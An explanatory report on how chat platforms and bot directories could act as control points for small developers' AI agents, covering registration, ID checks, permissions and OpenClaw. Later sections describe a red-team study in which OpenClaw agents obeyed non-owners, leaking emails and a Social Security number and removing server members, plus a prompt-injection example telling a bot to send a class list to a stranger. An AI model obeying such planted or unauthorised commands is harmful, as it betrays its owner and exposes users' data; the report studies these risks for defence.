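# Chat platforms and bot directories as control points for small developers' AI agents

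## How small developers' agents reach people through chat platforms

A chat platform is a messaging service that lets outside software take part in conversations. Discord, Telegram, Slack and WhatsApp are the best-known examples. The software appears as a bot, an account that a program runs through the platform's official interface, and people message it much as they would a friend. For years most bots followed fixed scripts to do things like delete spam, play music or run polls. Since about 2023, a growing number have used an AI language model, and some have become agents, meaning the model chooses and carries out actions as well as writing replies.

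Building a bot takes little money and modest skill. Telegram alone has more than 10 million bots, according to *Bots*, its introduction for developers, and the service is free for both developers and users. Many bot builders are small developers, meaning individuals or very small teams with no compliance staff, so it is hard to hold their agents to a safety standard directly. However, the platforms already decide who may run a bot, what it may read and how fast it may act. Directories, which list and rank bots on websites or inside apps, influence which ones people find. Whether these intermediaries could also enforce safety requirements depends first on what passes through them.

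### From a question to an answer

Suppose a student builds a homework bot for a class group on Telegram. She has registered it and received a token, a secret key that proves to Telegram that a request comes from the bot. A classmate addresses the bot by name and asks what is due on Friday.

The question travels from the classmate's phone to Telegram's servers. Telegram does not run the student's program, so it passes the message to the program through an intermediary server, which also handles encryption. Developers reach this server through the Bot API. (An API is the set of requests through which outside software reads from and acts on a platform.) The student's program either checks the server for new messages at short intervals or gives it a web address to deliver them to. This program and the AI model it uses make up the bot's back end. Developers can write the program in any language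 and run it on their own device, on a server or in the cloud (Tsuchiya, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *A Large-Scale Study of Telegram Bots*).

Telegram does not see the next steps. The back end puts the question into a prompt, along with the student's standing instructions, some earlier messages and a list of tools the model may use. It sends the prompt to a model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, with a second secret key that identifies the account to bill. The model's training data doesn't include this class's deadlines, so the model returns a request to open the class calendar. The back end opens the calendar, sends its contents to the model and receives a finished sentence. An agent may repeat this loop dozens of times for a single message, and its tools may send emails or delete files as well as look up information.

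The back end then sends the sentence to Telegram with the token attached, and Telegram posts it in the group under the bot's name, with a "bot" label. Discord works similarly, and so do most bots on Slack and WhatsApp.

Telegram now has both messages, the time of each, the account that registered the bot, the groups the bot belongs to and every request made with its token. It does not have the student's code or instructions, and it cannot tell which model wrote the answer or that the back end opened a calendar. If the student switches to a cheaper model, or adds a tool that copies the group's messages to a stranger, the requests that reach Telegram may look the same. Tools that act on the platform itself are an exception. An agent must send a request through the API to delete a message or remove a member from a group, and Telegram can log or refuse that request.

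Outside researchers see even less. *Exploring the Security and Privacy Risks of Chatbots in Messaging Services* (Edu, Mulligan and colleagues, 2022) found public source code for 2,234 of 15,525 Discord bots, or 14%. To identify Telegram bots that used AI, Tsuchiya's team had to search the bots' descriptions for 45 keywords such as "chatgpt". A platform has more data, but it too would have to infer from a bot's messages whether a model or a script is writing them.

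### Who is involved, and what each can see

Seven parties have some part in the homework bot, although one person may fill several of the roles.

| Party | Part in the bot's work | What it can see | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Writes the program and instructions, picks the model and tools | Everything the back end handles | To run the bot at all |
| Model provider | Runs the model | Prompts, tool requests and results, replies | Access to the model |
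| Host | Supplies the computer on which the program runs | In principle, all code and data on that computer | The server |
| Platform | Carries the messages and issues the token | Messages, API requests, account data | The bot's access to every chat |
| Directory | Lists and ranks bots | The bot's description, links and votes | A listing |
| Person who installs the bot | Adds it to a group and grants its permissions | The permissions it asks for, its behaviour in the group | Entry to that group |
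| Users | Talk to it | Its replies and its label | Their own messages |

Most developers run their bots on someone else's server, because a bot has to answer at all hours and few people want to leave a laptop running for that. The guide to grammY, a software framework for Telegram bots, tells beginners that countless companies will run a bot for free. It also warns them that whoever owns the server can access all their messages and their users' data.

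Some people also skip the programming. Telegram's *Bots FAQ* tells non-developers that there is no ready-made way to create a working bot, but on Discord, Edu and colleagues found several services, including BotGhost and Autocode, that supply sample bots that customers can adapt without a technical background. Such a service provides much of the back end for many customers at once, so its role falls between developer and host.

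Splitting up the work in this way makes it hard to tell who is responsible for the result. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents and concluded that no single party in the chain bears clear responsibility. One of its cases is HubSpot, a business-software company whose customers assemble their own agents from templates. HubSpot cannot foresee every setting in which a customer will use an agent, and the customer cannot inspect the underlying model. Similarly, the student with the homework bot cannot inspect the model she uses, and Telegram cannot inspect her program.

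### Control points

A control point is a party that can set conditions for an agent because the agent needs its cooperation. Telegram is one for the homework bot, because the back end cannot read the question or post the answer without a valid token. The model provider is another. A directory is a weaker control point because the bot works without a listing, although fewer people find it.

Chat platforms appeal to regulators mostly because there are far fewer platforms than developers. Edu and colleagues counted 12,427 developers on a single Discord directory. To make each of them change something, a regulator would have to identify the person behind each username, in whatever country, and then persuade or compel that person. All 12,427 depend on Discord, which is one company with a legal department and the technical means to cut off a bot. Tsuchiya's team makes a similar argument about Telegram,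 advising moderators and police to concentrate on bots because there are far fewer bots than channels or users. Their data contain about 32,000 bots and 106,000 channels, and Telegram as a whole has more than 10 million bots and a billion users.

A platform can also do some things for every bot at once, with no effort from the developer. The simplest example is Telegram's "bot" label, which the student's bot carries automatically. By contrast, 21 of the 30 prominent agents that Staufer and colleagues examined had no documented default for telling people they were dealing with an AI. The word "bot" does not, however, distinguish an AI model from a short script.

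A control point's usefulness depends partly on whether it can check that developers follow its rules. Telegram can count a bot's messages, but it would have to trust the developer to follow a rule about the bot's instructions or choice of model. The model provider can see the prompts and tool requests that Telegram can't. A few providers are also control points much like the platforms, because almost all the agents in the index run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini.

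Developers can easily get around a platform's controls. A bot that loses its Discord account can reopen on Telegram, and a developer who runs a model on their own computer needs no model provider. Concentration also makes mistakes more harmful, since one badly written rule at Discord would affect thousands of harmless bots on the same day. There is still an advantage in dealing with a few platforms instead of many developers, but these limits mean it is largest for requirements a platform can verify from its own records.

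### OpenClaw

The student wrote her own back end, but since November 2025 people have been able to download one. That month Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the free, open-source agent that soon became OpenClaw, which a non-profit foundation now looks after. OpenClaw's documentation describes it as a "self-hosted gateway" between chat apps and AI agents. The owner installs it on a home computer or a rented server, gives it access to a model, and links it to one or more of Discord, Telegram, WhatsApp, Signal and iMessage. The owner can then message it from a phone, for instance to ask it to move a dentist's appointment, and the agent does the work on the home computer or server.

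*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) describes four layers that a message passes through inside the program. An access layer receives the message and converts it to a common format, whichever app it came from. A routing layer matches it to the right agent and conversation. A "business" layer does the reasoning and runs the tools, and a storage layer keeps the conversation, the results and the logs. All four layers are on the owner's machine. The chat platform has no copy of the logs, which an investigator would need to find out why an agent had deleted someone's files.

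OpenClaw also has access to much more than a typical bot. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), it can use local files, shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), emails, calendars and other accounts, and it can extend itself by installing add-ons or rewriting its own code. The add-ons, known as skills, come from a directory named ClawHub, which has had malicious entries.

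The software spread quickly. By May 2026, more than 360,000 users of GitHub, the main site for sharing code, had bookmarked it with a star, making it the sixth most-starred project there. It has also become easier to set up. InfoQ (2026) reported that version 2.0, which had 933 contributors, detects and uses ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions, API keys and local models already on the computer.

The important change for control points is that an OpenClaw owner is developer, installer and user at once, and also the host if the program runs at home. The agent then depends on only two outside parties, the model provider and the chat platform, or on the platform alone if the owner uses a local model. Its dependence on any one platform is weak, because the same gateway serves many chat apps and has its own browser interface.

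### Do most agents come from hobbyists?

It is hard to test whether hobbyists make most of the agents now in use, because nobody registers agents as such and a username does not show whether its owner has a company.

The nearest thing to a count comes from Edu and colleagues, who collected the listings on Top.gg, the leading directory of Discord bots, and grouped the developers by how many bots each had published. Of 12,427 developers, 11,070 had exactly one. Multiplying each group by its number of bots gives the share of bots that each group made:

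| Bots per developer | Developers | Share of developers | Bots | Share of bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,070 | 89.1% | 11,070 | 78.0% |
| 2 | 1,089 | 8.8% | 2,178 | 15.3% |
| 3 to 5 | 254 | 2.0% | 850 | 6.0% |
| 6 to 12 | 14 | 0.1% | 103 | 0.7% |
| Total | 12,427 | 100% | 14,201 | 100% |

Developers with a single bot made about 78% of the bots, assuming that each bot has one developer. The most productive developer on the site had published twelve, so no large studio dominated the supply. A regulator who dealt only with the 268 developers with three or more bots would have reached less than 7% of the bots.

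That is good evidence that the bots came from many developers, but much weaker evidence that those developers were hobbyists. A developer with one bot may be a company. Midjourney, a business that sells AI-generated images, reached its early customers through a bot on Discord. One person may also publish bots under many names. On Telegram, Tsuchiya and colleagues found 1,074 bots whose descriptions were identical to that of at least one other bot, and one bot that had reappeared 30 times under different usernames.

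The figures are also old. Edu and colleagues published them in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, so few of these bots could have used a modern language model, and even fewer were agents.

Hobbyists could easily have made most of the bots while most people used bots made by someone else, because bots differ widely in reach. Edu and colleagues ran a separate test on 500 of the most-voted bots, because those further down the list were mostly offline or installed nowhere. Even among these 500, the number of servers (Discord's word for communities) a bot was in ranged from 25 to 3 million. Counted by servers, the most widely installed bot has the same reach as 30,000 bots with a hundred servers each.

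None of the newer counts repeats the breakdown by developer. Top.gg's *Discord Bots and Discord Apps* page now invites visitors to explore "millions" of bots and apps, an advertising claim with no method behind it. In 2024, Tsuchiya's team collected 32,071 Telegram bots, of which 7,375 responded to a standard command. Of the full set, 607 (under 2%) mentioned AI in their descriptions. The true share is probably higher, because more than a third of the bots had no description to search, but AI bots still looked like a small minority in mid-2024.

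Measures of activity are little help in understanding how small developers' agents reach people. In *TeraGram* (2026), a dataset of Telegram messages, registered bots make up 0.4% of the users and wrote 0.14% of the messages. *Discord Unveiled* (Aquino, Bento and colleagues, 2025) collects 2.05 billion messages from 3,167 Discord servers and describes bots as central to how members interact and how communities are run. It covers only public servers, so it leaves out private conversations with a bot, where a personal assistant would send most of its messages.

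OpenClaw is the best recent evidence for the hobbyist claim. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, cites checks from late March 2026 that found about 500,000 OpenClaw installations exposed to the open internet. Unlike most bots in the older counts, these are all agents in the full sense. The count misses installations behind home routers and includes company servers and abandoned experiments, so it does not show how many people run OpenClaw. It is also unclear whether everyone who runs it counts as a developer, since someone who installs OpenClaw and connects an email account has deployed an agent but may not have written any code.

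The boom later slowed. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that the number of new add-ons per month and activity on the core code were both falling from their spring peaks by the end of the study. Downloads were uneven here too, with the top 10% of add-ons receiving 46.93% of the total.

Individuals plausibly now run most of the agents that people reach through chat apps, though nobody has measured this. Their agents probably don't account for most of the use. The argument for working through intermediaries doesn't depend on either share, because one directory has eleven thousand developers with one bot each, which is too many to supervise individually.

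Researchers who document agents in depth have mostly studied those of larger developers. The AI Agent Index began with 95 candidates and kept 30: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 tools for automating business tasks. To qualify, an agent had to plan and act with little supervision and handle a variety of tasks. It also needed some sign of impact, which could be 10,000 searches, 20,000 GitHub stars, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or one that belonged to one of several industry safety initiatives. The agent had to be open to the public, general-purpose and usable without engineering skills.

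The homework bot fails nearly all of these tests. It does one narrow job, and both it and the student are far below the thresholds for popularity and money. OpenClaw has far more stars than the rule requires, but it became famous only in early 2026, just after the cutoff of 31 December 2025.

The rules suit the index's purpose of describing the most influential products in detail, and its creators acknowledge that smaller agents may bring risks it does not capture. Even for these 30 products, they found no public information for 135 of 240 safety fields. Nobody appears to have compiled a similar index of small developers' agents. Such an index would draw on the platforms' own records of which accounts have registered bots, but Telegram, for one, offers no central public list, and Tsuchiya and colleagues had to compile theirs from links in messages and five independent directories.

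## Registering a bot and verifying who runs it

A platform's records about a bot start when someone registers it, and the big platforms have very different registration requirements. Telegram requires little more than a name. Slack requires a name and a workspace to install the bot in. Registering on Discord is just as easy at first, but Discord asks for an identity document once the bot is in enough servers. WhatsApp requires the developer to register as a business but doesn't always require proof that the business exists.

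### Telegram

A developer registers a Telegram bot by messaging BotFather, a bot that Telegram itself runs. According to Telegram's guide, the developer sends the command /newbot, then types a display name and a username, which must end in "bot" and can't be changed later. BotFather replies with the token, and the bot can then start work. Telegram doesn't ask for an identity document, a purpose or a description of the software. It does learn which Telegram account sent the command, and that account is normally linked to a phone number.

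One account can own up to 20 bots, or 40 with a Premium subscription, according to Telegram's *Client configuration*. Deleting a bot frees a place for another. An owner can also permanently transfer a bot to any user who has interacted with it, so the person who registered a bot isn't always the one who runs it.

Since April 2026, a Telegram bot can be registered to one person and run by another from the start. On 3 April, Telegram introduced Managed Bots, which let one bot run others on behalf of their owners. Suppose a developer wants to give every student a personal copy of her study-assistant bot. She switches on management mode in BotFather and posts a link containing a suggested name and username. A student opens the link, changes the suggestions if he likes, and confirms. Telegram creates the new bot in his name and notifies the developer's bot, which can then collect the new bot's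 token. With the token, her back end can read and answer the new bot's messages. The student writes no code and never sees the token. ForkLog, a news site, quotes a Telegram post of 25 April that advertised the feature to "anyone", with "no coding required".

Under Telegram's *Managed bots*, the technical description of the feature, the student fully owns the new bot, which counts towards his limit of 20. A person must confirm the creation of each bot, so a manager bot can't produce thousands by itself. But the student has little control in practice, because the developer wrote the program, picks the model and can replace the token whenever she likes. If a regulator or a moderator wrote to him as the registered owner about something the bot had done, he could delete it but couldn't change how it works. Telegram could trace a thousand misbehaving bots to one developer and deal with her alone,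 because each managed bot's profile data includes the identity of its manager.

### Slack and WhatsApp

Slack divides its users into workspaces, each of which usually belongs to one company or group. To register a bot, a developer opens Slack's app dashboard, enters a name and picks a workspace to develop it in. According to a tutorial from Salesforce, Slack's owner, the developer then selects the bot's permissions, clicks to install it, clicks "Allow" and receives a token. These steps include no identity check. However, the workspace's administrators may have to approve the app first, according to *Creating a new Slack App*, a guide for users of the open-source project Zowe. For a bot that someone builds for their own employer, this approval is probably a better safeguard than checking a passport, since the administrators know the developer and can ask what the bot is for, but it provides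 no check if the developer is also the administrator.

WhatsApp belongs to Meta, and its official interface is for businesses. Meta's *About the WhatsApp Business Platform* lists what a developer needs: a business portfolio (a container for everything a business runs on Meta's services), a WhatsApp account with a phone number, a second account for billing and message templates, and an app. Business verification is a separate step. According to ChatArchitect's *About business verification in Meta Business Suite*, a copy of Meta's help text, the business must be a legal entity registered with local authorities, with an official phone number or mailing address. Its representative must then receive a code at the business's phone number or email address, or prove control of its web domain.

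A hobbyist can start without verifying a business. According to Meta's *Messaging Limits*, a new portfolio may start conversations with 250 people in any 24 hours. The limit can rise to 2,000 if the owner verifies the business or delivers 2,000 well-rated messages to different people within 30 days, which would take at least eight days at the starting limit. Replies to people who have recently written to the bot don't count toward the limit. A homework bot that only answers questions might therefore never need verification, while a bot that sends unprompted reminders to a few hundred pupils would soon need it.

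The rules are stricter for developers who build bots for other people's businesses. Meta's *Business Verification* requires their apps to be connected to a verified business before users from other businesses can grant those apps permissions. *Facebook Launches Verification for Individual Developers* (Papamiltiadis, 2018) announced a separate route for individuals after many developers told the company they had no business to verify. *Developer Platform will now require Business Verification for Advanced Access* (Curran, 2023) later announced that the higher level of access to any permission would require a verified business, so the 2018 route no longer seems to be enough for that level.

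### Discord's check at 100 servers

Anyone with a Discord account can create an app in the company's Developer Portal, get a token and invite the bot to servers. Until 2020, a bot could join any number of servers this way. That year Discord announced that bots would need verification to grow past 100 servers, and gave developers until 7 October to comply. Developers saw a banner inviting them to apply once their bot was in more than 75 servers. They sent an identity document to Stripe, a payments company that also checks identities, and answered questions about the bot's use of sensitive data. A person at Discord then reviewed the application, aiming to finish within five business days during the introductory months. Bots that passed received a check mark, while bots that didn't pass could stay in their existing servers but couldn't join more.

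In April 2021 Discord began requiring that the ID come from someone aged 16 or over, because Stripe had legal concerns about handling children's documents. A younger developer must find a parent, friend or teacher who will open a Discord account, take over ownership of the bot's team and submit their own ID. Discord told developers that this person must remain the owner permanently, with no exceptions.

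Discord changed the scheme again on 10 June 2026. *A Note to App Developers* separated verification from the review of privileged intents, the permissions for sensitive data such as message content. The privileged intents review now begins when a bot can reach 10,000 users, and the bot may keep joining servers during the review.

An app still needs verification to go beyond 100 servers, and the team's owner must still prove their identity through Stripe, according to Discord's *Getting Your App Verified* as it stood four days after the change. Discord's *Change Log* lists no later change to this through the end of October. Apparently, a person no longer reads the application. The developer works through a checklist in the portal and clicks a button when every item is green. An app must also be verified to sell subscriptions or appear in Discord's own directory, according to Discord's *Enabling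 Discovery*.

Discord therefore counts users to decide which bots need a data review, and servers to decide which developers need an identity check. A bot that reads messages in a single server of 500,000 people has to pass the data review, but its developer never has to show an ID. If a bot is in 101 servers with 20 members each, it reaches only about 2,000 people and needs no data review, but its developer has to show an ID. Discord justified the new user count in *Updated Requirements to How Apps Access Data in Servers* by pointing out that a bot in one large community could escape review under the old rule. The same argument applies to the identity check, which still depends on the number of servers.

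### What a verified identity is good for

Discord says verification is meant to stop bad actors from growing and to give it a way to act against any that get through. Both would be useful to a safety regime, which would first gain someone to contact. Discord emails its questions about a verified bot to the team's owner, and its *Bot Verification FAQ for Parents Legal Guardians and Other Sponsors* describes the aim as making sure that bots at scale belong to real people who can answer for them. Stripe keeps the document until a year after the bot is deleted, and owners have to renew it every three years.

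Only a few of Discord's security and legal staff can see these documents, however, and only in cases such as data breaches, large-scale privacy violations and crime. Discord says that spambots and "a bot deleting channels in a server" don't qualify. An agent that misread an instruction and deleted a community's channels presumably wouldn't qualify either. Discord could still email the owner or shut the bot down, but it wouldn't use the documents to identify the owner.

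The second gain is that a banned developer finds it harder to start again. Doing so is very easy on Telegram, which helps to explain how one bot in Tsuchiya and colleagues' data kept coming back under new usernames. A developer banned from Discord can also open a new account, but the new bot can't grow past 100 servers unless they find another ID. This assumes that Discord rejects an ID it has already linked to a ban, and that the developer can't find someone willing to verify in their place. Such stand-ins are ordinary under Discord's rule for under-16s, since the verified owner of a teenager's bot may be a parent who doesn't know which model it uses.

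Verifying a developer's identity doesn't show what the bot does. Stripe can confirm that the student with the homework bot is who she says she is, but the check doesn't cover the bot's instructions or tools, and she can change both the day after she passes. Verification also helps little if someone steals the bot's token, because the name on file is the victim's.

Many bots also never join enough servers to be checked. Even among the popular bots that Edu and colleagues tested, the least widespread was in well under 100 servers. A personal agent that talks to one owner is even further from the threshold. Discord could lower the threshold to cover more bots, but it would then have to collect documents from many more people, most of whom have done nothing to cause concern.

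### What developers object to

Discord's verification check doesn't affect most hobbyists, because their bots never reach 75 servers. It burdens developers whose bots become popular, and some of them have complained about it for years.

Many of the complaints are about privacy. In the petition *Keep the Zandercraft Bot Online and Change Discord's Verification Process*, a bot developer named Maitland refused to send government ID to Stripe and warned of the consequences if Stripe had a data breach. The petition drew only 14 supporters, but another developer raised similar concerns in *How is "Verification" ID data used?*, a post on Discord's support forum. That developer asked whether Discord could see names, addresses and birthdates, and couldn't find a privacy policy that answered the question.

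Later, in September 2025, attackers got into the systems of a customer-service contractor that Discord no longer works with. Windows Central reported that the breach exposed the personal data of some 70,000 users, and the digital-rights group EFF noted that it involved age-verification data. The records that bot developers give Stripe are separate, and no comparable breach of them appears to have come to light. But the contractor breach makes the objection harder to dismiss as hypothetical. It also counts against lowering the threshold, since a leak from a larger store of documents would do more harm.

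Age is a more awkward problem, because Discord admits users from 13 in most countries and many of them write bots. When Discord raised the minimum age for verification, it let "hundreds" of already verified developers keep their status, which suggests that under-16s had built a fair number of the popular bots. The forum post *Bot verification with an ID is a huge issue* argues that many teenagers have no ID and that their parents find the procedure suspicious. Some adults have trouble too. In *Bot owner KYC verification*, a developer with valid national documents reported that Stripe's form couldn't process them, and that Discord's support staff had suggested permanently transferring the bot to someone else. One complaint doesn't show how common this is, but an identity check that depends on a single contractor will exclude people wherever that contractor's coverage is poor.

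The same forum post makes two further objections. The first is that verification takes so long that by the time a bot passes, its moment of popularity is over and rivals have taken its place in the directories. Discord's June 2026 changes should have eased this, since the data review no longer halts growth, although the company doesn't publish waiting times. The second is that the number of servers a bot is in is a poor guide to risk. The post compares a bot that can only convert centimetres to inches with one that moderates a server and could delete most of it. It proposes requiring strict verification for powerful access and leaving harmless bots alone. This is a good argument, and Discord partly follows this approach by tying its data review to what a bot can read and how many people it reaches. The post's other suggestions are weaker. Asking for ID only from bots that charge money would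 exempt a free bot that steals data, and a refundable one-dollar payment would show that someone has a bank card but give Discord little leverage over them.

The sharpest complaints are about refusals that Discord wouldn't explain. In 2021 the bot developer andre601 published a survey of 39 other developers in *Let's talk about your verification system Discord*. Seventeen said that Discord had flagged their bots for "inorganic growth", meaning a pattern of new installations that looked artificial. Twelve had appealed and lost, and 11 of those had received the same message, in which Discord called the growth pattern "concerning" and declined to give details. Andre601 suspected that the cause was directories, which are meant to bring bots new installations. One respondent's bot had joined dozens of servers the day after a directory approved it.

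The respondents were self-selected, and developers with a grievance had more reason to answer, so 17 out of 39 can't be taken as the refusal rate. It is plausible that directory listings set off the flags, but the survey doesn't establish it. A developer could cheat the threshold by creating dozens of empty servers and adding a bot to all of them, and a simple count of new installations would look much the same as it would after a successful launch. Discord had some reason to keep its test secret, because a cheat who knew the details could work around them. But it could have told honest developers whether the problem was the speed of growth or the kind of servers involved without revealing much that a cheat couldn't guess.

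## What a bot may read and do

Platforms limit what a bot can do in a group through the permissions they grant it, not by knowing who runs it. Each permission lets the bot do one kind of thing, such as delete messages. Platforms check permissions whenever a bot sends a request, so they can enforce them without seeing the bot's back end.

### Permissions on Discord, Slack and Telegram

Discord's system is the most detailed. Discord's *Permissions* lists 52 permissions, from adding emoji reactions to banning members. Whoever adds a bot to a server sees the permissions it requests before agreeing. The bot then holds its permissions through a role, as human members do, and the server's managers can change what a role may do in a particular channel (one of the rooms that make up a server). Roles are also ranked, and a bot can only kick or ban members whose highest role ranks below its own. A moderation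 bot ranked below the moderators therefore can't remove them.

Discord's administrator permission includes all the other permissions and lets its holder bypass the restrictions on individual channels. Discord tells server owners to grant it to people or bots only with "the utmost caution".

Discord has also been narrowing its permissions. It says that since 23 February 2026, the permission to delete other people's messages no longer includes pinning them. In August the company announced that bots would stop seeing the names of channels they can't open. Before this change, a bot that couldn't read a private channel called "layoffs" could still learn that it existed.

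Slack divides an app's permissions into scopes. One lets the app view information about calls, for example, and another lets it start and manage them. Depending on the workspace's settings, either an administrator or an ordinary member can grant scopes. For *Bots can Snoop*, Chou, Lin and colleagues (2024) built test bots on several platforms and found that Slack's newer scopes can confine a bot to messages that mention it. Bots on the older permission model could read messages without restriction.

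Telegram gives a group's managers less choice. They can make a bot an administrator, revoke that status or remove the bot, but they can't adjust its other permissions, according to *Bot Among Us* (Chou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a separate project with the same first author. Telegram also doesn't show whether a bot can read all of a group's messages until someone adds the bot.

### When a bot has more rights than its user

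Suppose a class's Discord server has a moderation bot with permission to ban members. A student without that permission types the bot's ban command with a classmate's name. Discord checks that the bot has permission to ban people, but it leaves the developer to check whether the student does. If the developer forgot to add that check, the bot bans the classmate. Security researchers call this a re-delegation attack, because the bot uses its permission on behalf of someone who lacks it.

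To see how often developers forget to check a user's role or permissions, Edu and colleagues searched the public code of 925 JavaScript bots and 718 Python bots for four expressions that perform such checks. They found at least one in 73% of the JavaScript bots but in under 3% of the Python bots. The Python figure is doubtful because the four expressions appear to come from the main JavaScript library for Discord. Its Python counterpart has different names for the same checks, so the search probably missed many of them. The 250 JavaScript bots with no match are better evidence of forgotten checks, although some may not need one, such as a bot that only tells jokes.

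The permission check is easier to write now because when someone uses one of a bot's registered commands, Discord sends the bot that person's roles and permissions. A server's managers can also restrict a command to certain roles, members or channels. But Discord doesn't require developers or managers to use either feature.

Workplace platforms have had a similar problem, in which an app can exceed the rights of the person who installs it. *Hazard Integrated* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2022) examined 12 platforms, including Slack, Microsoft Teams and Discord, and reported 55 security issues. Part of the testing used a tool that worked out how to call each platform's API functions and checked whether an app could exceed its installer's rights. On Slack, an ordinary member could install a ten-line app that asked to preview Google Docs links, and the app would then receive every such link posted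 in the workspace, even in private channels that the member couldn't enter. A member could also install an app with harmless permissions, add sensitive ones later without anyone being notified, and drop them after using them.

Slack acknowledged a different flaw, which let one app take over another's command, and paid the researchers a bounty. It didn't consider the link previews a threat, because it assumed everyone in a workspace could be trusted. Slack may have changed these features since 2022, but its answer matters for agents because they act on instructions from anyone in the conversation.

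The developer of a conventional bot can make each command check who is using it. With an agent, the model may have to decide whom to obey, unless the developer builds that check into the tools. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six OpenClaw agents on two Discord servers and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them over two weeks. The agents carried out most harmless-looking requests from people who weren't their owners. One gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number when asked directly, but disclosed it when asked for the email that contained it. A non-owner also got an agent to remove members from the server.

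The experiment was meant to show that such failures happen, so it gives no failure rate. The agents had unusually free access to their machines, and they resisted some of the attacks. Discord's permissions could have stopped an agent from removing members, but not from handing over emails, because the inbox was outside Discord.

### What Discord bots asked for in 2022

The main measurement of how much access bots request is now four years old. Edu and colleagues collected 20,915 bots from the directory Top.gg and could read the permission requests of 15,525. The others had broken invitation links, had disappeared or took too long to load.

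Of the 15,525 bots, 8,521 (55%) asked for administrator rights. Only the permission to send messages was requested more often (59%). Bots commonly asked for other permissions on top of administrator rights, which is redundant and suggests that some developers didn't understand the system. Many probably asked for everything because it was easier than working out what they needed. Server owners who agreed gave a stranger's program the power to delete their channels.

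Only 676 bots (4.35%) linked to a privacy policy, and three of those links didn't work. An automated keyword search found no policy that fully described what the developer did with people's data, and many policies were generic.

The researchers also tested whether bots were spying. They put each of 500 of the most-voted bots into its own private server, with five fake users and 25 messages of ordinary-looking conversation. They also posted a web link, an email address, a PDF and a Word document, each set to alert them if anyone used or opened it. One bot, Melonian, triggered an alert. Someone, apparently the developer looking around manually, opened the link and the Word document, then posted a message expressing confusion through the bot's account. The bot needed neither the link nor the document for its work.

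The test caught one bot in 500, but it could only detect snoops who took the bait. It would have missed a bot that quietly copied the conversation to a database. The result therefore shows that a developer can read a private server's messages and files without its members noticing, but it is weak evidence of how many do.

### Discord's privileged intents

Discord's privileged intents cover three kinds of data. The first is message content, including attachments and polls. The second is the member list and notices of who joins and leaves. The third is presence, which is whether people are online, what they are playing or listening to, and whether they are on a phone or a computer. All three are off by default, and Discord says most bots don't use them.

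In Discord's developer portal, the developer of a small bot can switch on privileged intents, which give the bot access to restricted data, without asking anyone. Larger bots need approval. According to Discord, this rule has applied since 10 June 2026 to bots that more than 10,000 unique users can see; before then, it applied to bots in 100 or more servers. The owner receives a notice and has 90 days to apply, and the bot keeps its access during the review. Owners must then reapply every year. If they miss a deadline, the bot loses access to the data but stays online, and they can apply again at any time.

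Discord illustrates the change with a bot in 50 large servers and another in 200 small ones. Suppose both bots read message content, each large server has 1,000 members, and each small one has 40.

| | 50 servers of 1,000 | 200 servers of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Users who can see the bot | Up to 50,000 | Up to 8,000 |
| Before 10 June 2026 | No review | Review, with no new servers until it ended |
| Since 10 June 2026 | Review, while the bot keeps growing | No review |

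The user totals are upper limits because Discord counts each person once, however many of the servers they belong to. Even if the average member of the large servers were in four of them, the first bot would still reach 12,500 people and need a review. Discord doesn't show developers the count, so they have to estimate it.

The drawback of counting users is that the second bot can now read the messages of 8,000 people without Discord asking its developer why. Discord will almost never review a personal agent in one or two servers.

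The review is also limited in what it can establish. MEE6, a company whose moderation bot is in millions of servers, lets customers run personalised copies of it. MEE6's *How To Fill Discord's Privileged Intents Form for Your Custom Bot* takes those customers through the application field by field, with answers to copy. The form asks why the bot needs each intent and requests screenshots or video of the feature. It also asks whether the developer stores data outside Discord, encrypts it and will use messages to train AI models. Copying answers is reasonable here because the customers' bots all run MEE6's software, but it shows that much of the review relies on what applicants write.

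Discord's reviewers can judge whether a feature exists and whether it could work without the data, but they can't check whether the back end encrypts stored messages. None of the fields in MEE6's guide covers whether the bot sends messages to an outside AI model. A developer whose agent sends every message to a model provider could truthfully answer that she doesn't train models on them.

The yearly renewal is probably the most useful part of the new rules for agents. Discord introduced it because a bot may serve a very different purpose a year after approval, and replacing a script with an AI model is that kind of change. However, the review covers only what a bot reads. Discord's documentation describes no similar review for bots that can ban members or delete channels, so whoever installs the bot decides whether to grant it those powers.

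### From reading every message to answering commands

Many older bots responded to messages that began with a code such as "!help", and had to receive every message to find the few meant for them. *Bots can Snoop* (Chou et al.) describes a bot that posted links to programming tutorials when someone typed "?go" and a topic. Of 246,685 messages in its server, 580 (0.24%) began with the code. The bot could read all the others, including one in which a user had accidentally pasted an email address.

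In January 2022, its developers switched to slash commands, which Discord now recommends to everyone. A user types a slash, picks a command from a menu and fills in the details, and Discord sends the bot only that. According to Discord's *You Might Not Need a Privileged Intent*, a bot without access to message content is still notified of other messages, but their text is blank. It can read private messages sent to it, messages that mention it, most replies to its messages, and its own posts. A user can also right-click any message and send it to the bot.

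Discord has been closing ways around its limits on which bots can read message content. A search function it documented in March 2026 works only for bots with access to that content. In April, Discord stopped bots from forwarding messages they can't read. It gave no reason, but a bot can always read its own posts, so a bot may have been able to read a message by forwarding it.

The change barely affects a tutorial bot. An AI agent loses more, because much of its usefulness comes from following a conversation. Suppose three classmates argue about whether the teacher moved Friday's deadline, and one of them tags the homework bot to ask, "So who's right?" If the bot has access to message content, it can read the argument and compare it with the calendar; otherwise, it receives only the question and has to ask what it means. The developer can store messages addressed to the bot, but she can't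 recover the ones it never received.

The missing context also protects the agent. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, so it may follow a command hidden in the material. This attack is called prompt injection. If the homework bot reads everything, anyone in the server can post a message telling it to send the class list to a stranger, and the bot may pick that message up while answering someone else. An attacker whose target reads only messages addressed to it has to tag the bot openly or get another user to pass the message on.

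That makes an attack easier to notice but doesn't prevent it. An agent may also read web pages, emails and files, which Discord doesn't control. In many of the cases that Shapira and colleagues describe, the attacker openly asked the agent to do something, and it did. Restricting what an agent reads helps against instructions planted in other people's conversations, but protecting against direct requests requires a check on who may command the agent.

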